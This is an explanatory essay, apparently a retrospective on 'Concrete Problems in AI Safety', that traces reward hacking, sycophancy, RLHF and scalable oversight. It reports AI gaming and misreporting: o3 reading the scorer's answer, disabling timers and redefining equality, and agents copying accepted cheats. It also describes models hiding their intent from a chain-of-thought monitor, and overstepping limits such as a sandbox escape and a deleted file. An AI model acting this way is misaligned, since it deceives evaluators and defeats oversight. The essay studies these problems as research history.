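Wireheading had its own, more theoretical literature. Daniel Dewey, who was at Open Philanthropy by the time he commented on the 2016 paper, had written about agents that would have no incentive to tamper with their rewards. So had Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University. Others had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its perceptions so that it seems to be getting high reward. Dewey belonged to the alignment community. Everitt and Hutter are harder to classify, since they were academics who worked on the mathematics of very general agents, and Everitt later co-wrote DeepMind's *Specification gaming*.

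"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated such cases as one problem. It criticized existing work on the problem as mostly theoretical and called for experiments that induce reward hacking and test solutions. It also suggested building richer worlds in which delusion boxes arise naturally.

### The boat race

The best-known example came by accident six months later. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

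The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circuit so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game was working correctly and the agent did not tamper with it, so this was reward hacking without wireheading. Goodhart's law is the natural explanation.

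Clark and Amodei linked the episode to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and suggested other ways to set goals. An agent could imitate people playing the game, learn from human feedback, or train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They saw a problem with the last approach, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

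Agents can also exploit human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples of such behaviour. In one, an agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They argued that better learning algorithms would make the problem worse because they are more likely to find intricate loopholes.

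### Language models that cheat

Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, today's language models can explain what a task is for and why cheating on it would be wrong, but they sometimes cheat anyway. The fullest early evidence is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Most of the report's examples come from o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

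In one task, METR asked o3 to make a small graphics-chip program run fast. The scoring program had already calculated the right answer for comparison. o3's code searched the scoring program for that answer, returned it, and disabled the timing mechanism. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the correct answer came out true. These tricks look like wireheading, but METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. Its behaviour is evidence of habits it had picked up in training.

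How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task, so a model's "cheating rate" should be reported with the tasks used to measure it. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks, and in about 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let o3 see the whole scoring function, which METR suspects made it easier to get around, though the tasks may also have been harder. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which o3 played chess against an engine it could not beat fairly. o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won a normal game.

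METR also tested whether o3 could recognise what it was doing by asking it ten times, after one hack, whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. Telling o3 beforehand not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR admits the scenario was contrived and o3 may have been able to tell. People who did the same tasks for money had a similar incentive to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done so in this way.

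These counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and also had another model read the transcripts, but each method missed cases that the other caught. METR also left out one task in which models often used forbidden operations, because it could not tell whether they were exploiting a lax scorer or had forgotten the instruction.

### Training against cheating

One possible remedy for reward hacking is to penalise a model each time a second model spots it cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried something like this in 2025 with reasoning models on coding tasks. According to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a monitor that read the models' written reasoning could detect their cheating. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the models heavily on that reward, the models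 kept cheating and stopped writing down that they intended to.

The monitor had become another imperfect measure that the models learned to satisfy. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a related remedy in 2016, giving an agent negative reward for planning to overwrite its reward function. The OpenAI result suggests that this remedy could fail when the agent's written reasoning is the only evidence of its plans. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not prevent concealment either. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models penalized only for their final actions learned to conceal cheating, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

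For this reason METR was almost glad that o3 cheated so openly. If blatant cheating disappeared, METR wrote, evaluators would need to check more carefully whether it had stopped or had only become harder to see. METR preferred to use a monitor to find the loopholes and close them in the scoring program, without punishing the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The tasks were different from METR's, so this does not show that models have become less honest.

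Another worry is that learning to cheat may affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. Its title refers to "natural emergent misalignment", meaning bad behaviour that nobody had directly trained for. Vaid cites it, with three other studies, as evidence that cheating learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. Anthropic published further research in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If this holds generally, reward hacking matters even when the particular hack is trivial.

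### Cheating that spreads

Vaid, at Harvard Business School, found that models can learn to cheat from one another without further training. He ran 17 experiments, whose designs he had fixed in advance, with 20,111 agents. Most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. He told agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

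Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid attributed the difference to one line in the team instructions, a promise to accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. When he added that line to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

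Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

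Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission, much as people litter more where others have littered. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. But a cheat in the record also shows agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied, so permission has some effect, but it can't explain all the copying.

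The spread also had limits. When Vaid gave the agents in the large networks a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. An honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating sharply, to 20% of agents, if it came before the cheat had been accepted, but much less, to 82%, if it came afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid had usually planted the first cheat, so we can't infer from the experiments how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

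### Rates in December 2026

The broadest comparison of current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

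| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

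The small differences near the top mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The larger differences are hard to dismiss. One company's models can differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a capable agent does not have to cheat at the higher rates. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking is wider than the one in the 2016 paper. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and Gray Swan counted this as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues would more naturally have called it a side effect, because the agent did free up the space but harmed something its task did not mention.

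The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a collection of 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

### What became of the remedies

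Of the ten remedies that Amodei and colleagues sketched in 2016, four have clear counterparts today.

**Careful engineering** meant testing the reward code, proving parts of it correct and isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. Everyone who trains agents now does some of this, but as Amodei and colleagues expected, it has not caught every bug. METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating and had tried them out on people and models first. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

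**Trip wires** are deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. If an agent exploits one, the designer gets an alert and stops it. Evaluators have taken up this idea most directly. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants detectable hacks in a widely used set of computing tasks, so that a program can count the cheating without a human or another model judging it. Vaid's faulty tests serve the same purpose. Both only measure cheating, whereas *Concrete Problems* also proposed stopping the agent immediately. The paper also warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and cheat elsewhere.

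**Adversarial reward functions** would be agents themselves, searching for cases that the first agent rates highly but a person would not. The nearest thing in use is models that monitor other models, but these mostly inspect work after it is done and do not search for failures in advance. Amodei and colleagues also thought the checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, which is difficult to arrange for a company's best model.

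**Multiple rewards** combine several measures in the hope that no single trick works on them all. Suppose a ceiling camera in the office also counts messes. By its count, the robot with closed eyes scores −20.5. If the designer uses the lower of the two scores, cleaning wins easily, at −10. If the designer averages them, the robot with closed eyes scores −10.5, and cleaning wins by only half a point. A rug over the dirt still hides it from both cameras. AI companies routinely use multiple rewards, and one has described in detail how the method went wrong.

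### The flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

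Whether this was reward hacking depends on the definition. GPT-4o earned more reward by behaving in a way that OpenAI's published guidelines discourage, which fits the definition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But METR uses the term for cheating, and GPT-4o didn't clearly cheat. It exploited no bug, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings accurately recorded that many users preferred the flattering answers. One could reasonably say that OpenAI chose the wrong behavior to reward and the model learned it.

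ChatGPT's flattery is best described as a case of Goodhart's law, and as reward hacking only in the broad sense the term had in 2016. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was informative, but it became less so once training optimized for it. This account rests on OpenAI's own cautious diagnosis. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part", and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

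The tests had the same weakness, since people tend to like compliments. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable user results.

### Practice and credit

Reward hacking is now widely measured, both by AI laboratories in their research and by outside groups such as METR and Gray Swan. NIST, the US standards agency, treats it as a growing threat to AI testing, since a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is. Companies also use several methods against it, but they rarely publish how much each one helps.

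The evidence that anyone requires a good result before releasing a model is weaker. METR found o3 cheating before its release and saw similar behaviour in the version OpenAI released, so the finding had not led OpenAI to eliminate the problem. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, a relative of reward hacking, to its release process and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when user tests look good.

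Several people share the credit for naming the problem. Economists already had Goodhart's law, engineers had reported individual hacks, and theorists in both academia and the alignment community had analysed wireheading. Amodei and colleagues deserve credit for treating these as one problem. Ten years later, Vaid still cites them for the definition, along with a 2022 paper by Skalse, Krueger and two colleagues.

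Credit for proposing methods is more divided. Amodei and colleagues borrowed sandboxes from computer security and adversarial reward functions from existing work on networks trained against each other. Their trip wires anticipated today's planted hacks, but that alone does not show that later researchers got the idea from them. Engineers at the companies, most of them unnamed, deserve most of the credit for putting methods into use.

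Nobody yet has a strong claim to credit for showing that a method works. Vaid showed that a timely warning reduces copying in one kind of task. The low cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have found something effective, but it isn't possible to tell from the rates alone which part of the training produced them, or whether the remaining cheating has become harder to detect.

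## Scalable oversight: learning from scarce human judgement

Amodei and colleagues used a cleaning robot to explain the problem of scalable oversight. A person could judge the robot's work very well by inspecting an office for a few hours, but this would take too long to repeat after each of thousands of training attempts. For most attempts, the robot has to learn from something easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy.

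### Learning when most rewards are hidden

The paper's main framework for the problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which works like ordinary reinforcement learning except that the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its episodes or time steps. The hidden rewards still count towards its performance. A footnote traces the discussion to an informal essay by one of the authors. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit Christiano with introducing the idea.

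Suppose the office robot cleans 1,000 times during training, and the inspector has time to examine the results of 100. The designer could throw away the other 900 and train the robot only on those 100. This works, but very slowly, and Amodei and colleagues treat it as the baseline to beat. The aim is for the robot to learn almost as fast as if the inspector had examined all 1,000.

In the active version, the agent chooses which episodes the inspector examines. If the robot has mopped the kitchen the same way fifty times, it will learn little from another inspection of the kitchen and would learn more by asking about the first evening it moved somebody's papers.

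The most influential proposal was to train a second model to predict the reward. The designer trains it on the 100 inspected episodes and uses its estimates for the other 900, with some allowance for their uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues also suggested using the 900 episodes to learn how the office works, since the robot can learn what its actions lead to without knowing how they would be rewarded.

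The predictor could rely on a chain of signals, each easier to obtain than the last. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches the inspector's verdict, and then that a check for visible dirt usually matches the user's answer. Amodei and colleagues thought this would give the robot a reason to be open about its work. If it hid a mess under the rug, the user would be pleased but the inspector would not, so the robot could no longer use the user's reaction to estimate its real reward. The argument works only if the inspector looks under the rug, because otherwise the robot would be rewarded for hiding the mess.

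Amodei and colleagues suggested a series of experiments, starting with one they expected to succeed. Researchers would show an agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and see whether it learned nearly as quickly as it would with every reward. They would then try Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring by asking for its reward at a few moments, such as when an enemy ship blew up, or might learn to read the score on the screen. Researchers could make reading the score harder to rely on by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. In the last experiment, a person would supply the rewards for a more complicated task, perhaps robot locomotion.

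The paper suggested two other ways to learn from limited human judgement. With distant supervision, people give a system general facts about its output instead of marking individual cases. They might tell a language program that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent rewards lower-level agents for completing tasks it gives them, so only the top-level agent has to learn from the scarce human reward.

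### Backflips and video games

A year later, two of the paper's six authors helped run a close version of the last of these experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without showing them the reward. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI by then, and three of their four co-authors worked at DeepMind.

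Contractors compared clips of the agent's behaviour rather than scoring them. Each contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call it a tie or say that the clips were impossible to compare.

A reward model then learned to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a reward, and the rewards add up to a total for the clip, r_A for clip A and r_B for clip B. The formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

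P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 5 and clip B a total of 3. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

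Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so the model changes most when it gave a high probability to the wrong choice. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals, so totals of 105 and 103 would give the same result. This is why the researchers rescaled the rewards before training the agent on them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95, however large the gap.

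Three processes ran at the same time. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to increase its predicted reward, the system sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to compare, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The researchers usually trained three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, a form of the active learning proposed in 2016. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

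The researchers had to keep collecting new comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent exploited the gap. In the table tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally went on forever.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
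| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but often short of training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Moving forward on one leg, by a simulated two-legged robot | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

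The last three tasks are the most persuasive, because nobody had a reward function for them. The Atari results were uneven. In Enduro's ordinary racing task, the agent trained on human feedback beat one standard algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car and the score did not. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

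The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Cutting the human time further would therefore have saved little. The evidence has some weaknesses, because each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the three new behaviours and two of the robotics tasks.

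These judgements were also much easier than the ones the 2016 paper addressed. A contractor answered in three to five seconds, while the imaginary inspector needed hours. Christiano and colleagues showed that a modest number of quick judgements can train an agent that needs vast amounts of practice. They did not test the harder part of the problem, which was whether a few slow, careful judgements can correct many quick and unreliable ones.

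### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the method of learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it into a research programme. It cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the earlier lists of problems it builds on.

At OpenAI, the method moved from games to text. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to make a language model continue passages in a particular style, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 for summaries. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him after he left.

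Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word on web pages rather than to do what users ask. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model to score its answers. This is close to what the 2016 paper had proposed, since people judged some of the outputs and a predictor scored the rest.

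OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respect, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias.

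The 85% figure can't be credited to RLHF alone, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' written answers. Comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated those answers is more informative. Contractors preferred InstructGPT in 73% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 in the formula above. Reinforcement learning therefore made a substantial difference, though a smaller one than the 85% figure suggests.

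Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" more broadly. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

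### RLHF in 2026

Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematics answer or runs tests on code. With rubrics, a language model grades an answer against explicit criteria. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes RLHF as the method for subjective qualities such as helpfulness, and credits verifiable rewards with large gains in mathematics and coding. Human feedback is still used for work that programs can't check, while the large-scale reinforcement learning that Lambert and Timbers describe as the centrepiece of recent training has developed alongside it.

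*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training is divided in this way. For tasks without a checkable answer, a second language model compares each response with a fixed reference response, having been trained on pairs that show which response is preferable. It marks down long answers, and responses with invented citations or overconfident claims get no reward. A third model checks whether the second model has reached the right preference for a bad reason. In the paper's tests, this check improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

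Some developers no longer collect new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, includes an RLHF stage in which an existing open reward model scores every response. This makes scarce human judgement go much further, because one team's reward model can train another team's language model. But no person compares the new model's own outputs during this stage, and the Pong agent of 2017 went wrong when its reward model stopped receiving new comparisons. Other developers get the judgements from an AI model, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method.

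The reward models have changed too. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found biases in them and developed alternatives to the Bradley–Terry approach. Some of the newer models predict which of two answers people will prefer without scoring either. This allows for circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Other new models score the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion.

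Developers clearly use RLHF in practice. The recipes above come from developers who publish their methods, but OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o shows that human preferences were also part of the reward for one of the most widely used models in 2025. Researchers measure the quality of reward models with standard benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that companies require a good result on them before release.

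### Who invented it?

The name RLHF dates from about 2021, but the idea is older. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. One was Riad Akrour's group at the Université Paris-Sud, and the other included Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier. Hüllermeier co-wrote the survey, so he has a stake in this history, but Christiano and colleagues cite the same line of work.

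Learning from a person's approval goes back further still. Knox and Stone introduced one such method in *TAMER* (2008) and developed it further in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing buttons. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action it expects the person to like best.

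TAMER therefore already had a learned model of human judgement. Unlike in RLHF, the agent does not plan ahead. Its discount factor is 0, according to the project's page at the University of Texas at Austin, so it ignores later rewards. Knox and Stone thought planning was unnecessary because the trainer would already consider an action's long-term effects when approving it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER learned a reward function, but say it did so in much simpler settings, where an agent could learn good behaviour relatively quickly.

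Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots. When the goal concerns the whole swarm, an expert can't easily write a reward function for one robot and can't demonstrate the behaviour, but can tell which of two performances is better. In their method, *APRIL*, the agent performs, the expert compares the performance with the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert values. It then chooses a new performance that should be both good and informative. A couple of dozen comparisons were enough for two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning a simulated cancer treatment.

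The use of short clips came from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, also in 2012. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. In Wilson's experiments, however, the feedback came from a computer model instead of a person.

*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) is the work closest to the 2016 proposal. They taught a robot to grasp objects by having an expert rate some of its attempts on a numerical scale. A statistical model predicted the ratings of the other attempts and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. The system asked the expert for another rating only when that uncertainty was large compared with the usual noise in the ratings. What the robot learned from grasping a box also helped it learn to grasp a pestle. One of the paper's diagrams labels the approach "Semi Supervised Reward Learning",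 two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used almost the same words. Amodei and colleagues cite this work as a version of their reward predictor that uses direct human feedback, so they weren't claiming the predictor as new.

Daniel and colleagues had considered and rejected comparisons. Saying which of two attempts is better conveys only one bit of information, whereas psychological experiments suggest that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging a single quality. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their reward model for the robotics tasks also learned much better from comparisons, but a program supplied the scores in that test, so it didn't measure how well people rate. Companies have since used both comparisons and ratings, including the rankings for InstructGPT and the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT.

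Christiano and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that others had already considered the basic approach, and that their main contribution was scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's methods worked on small discrete problems or ones with up to four degrees of freedom, and relied on hand-written features. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents used no hand-written features. Because people compared short clips, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. They had to change the training procedure to make the approach work with neural networks, for example by combining several reward models.

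The alignment community did not invent learning from human preferences, and the 2017 paper doesn't claim that it did. But the paper did more than repeat earlier work on faster computers. A deep learning agent might need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody had yet shown that people could guide one with a reasonable amount of feedback.

Academic machine learning researchers therefore deserve most of the credit for proposing the method, especially Knox and Stone, the two groups of 2011, Wilson's group and Daniel's. Christiano and colleagues deserve most of the credit for showing that it works with deep reinforcement learning. For language, that credit goes to the OpenAI teams that followed, though Ouyang and colleagues cite a range of earlier studies that used human feedback for dialogue, translation and other tasks. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, so that team has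 the best claim to have put RLHF into wide use.

Credit for naming the problem is harder to assign. Knox, Akrour and Daniel had all written about the difficulty of specifying rewards, and Akrour and Daniel had tried to economise on an expert's time. Amodei and colleagues named scalable oversight and presented it as a safety problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers now seldom use the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", but point out that training on a reward model is a form of it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has an unusually direct link to RLHF, since Christiano and Amodei worked on both it and the later RLHF paper, which cites its concern about misspecified goals.

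### Did it help?

Some people in the alignment community think the work on RLHF deserves blame rather than credit. Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published in January, two months after ChatGPT came out.

In his view, the simplest plausible ways to align an AI involve training it on people's evaluations of its actions. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human evaluations was too expensive, so they took little interest in its deeper difficulties. He wanted to get the basic method working so that research could move on to the harder problems. He had considered using artificial feedback in the first project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback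 from real people would be more convincing.

Christiano thinks companies would have developed RLHF without him, but later, once it mattered commercially, unless some cruder technique had worked just as well. He believes Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

The main objection is that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one reader argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the reader estimated that it had added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Another reader argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have.

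Christiano replied that RLHF mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than its form, which let ordinary people talk to it easily when most of them hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training the model to imitate good conversations. Even if ChatGPT did add $10 billion to AI investment, this was only 2% to 5% of the reader's own estimate of the total, and Christiano guessed that it might bring artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, one or two weeks closer. On the dilemma, he said that changing when or how something happens matters even if it is bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

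His answer to the dilemma is convincing, since people can speed up a development that was coming anyway, for better or worse. His claim about ChatGPT is harder to assess. He based it partly on the modest difference he saw between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model, but text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the answers that people rated highest, so both had benefited from human feedback. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed something else. In 73% of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model that only imitated written answers. This suggests a larger effect, though it doesn't measure how much customers would pay for the difference.

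The first reader later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence on the other side. Sydney behaved so badly that the reader thought it had little commercial value, and an outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. This evidence is weak because Microsoft might have done its other training poorly.

If RLHF added little to ChatGPT, the charge that it sped up AI is weaker, but it also can't have done much directly for safety. Christiano's defence therefore depends heavily on the research that RLHF was meant to make possible, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He concedes that he had expected such methods to start giving interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. The objection he finds most compelling is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime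 on something better suited to small models.

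## Scalable oversight: checking work that people cannot judge unaided

Christiano hoped that RLHF would clear the way for research on the harder problem of training an AI to do work that people can't judge well, however long they look at it. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight, but in 2016 the term meant something narrower. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a few hours of inspection would be enough to judge the robot's work, and worried only that nobody could spare those hours thousands of times.

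Newer papers often cite the 2016 paper for the harder problem of checking work that people cannot judge unaided, although its section on scalable oversight is about the cost of oversight. Two 2026 papers that cite it are examples. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, defines scalable oversight as "supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans", and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* defines it similarly.

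Christiano and Amodei, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper, were among the first to move on to the harder problem of overseeing work that people can't judge unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called some tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such a task, or take in enough of what an agent sees to judge how well the agent did it.

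### A report too long to read and a proof too hard to follow

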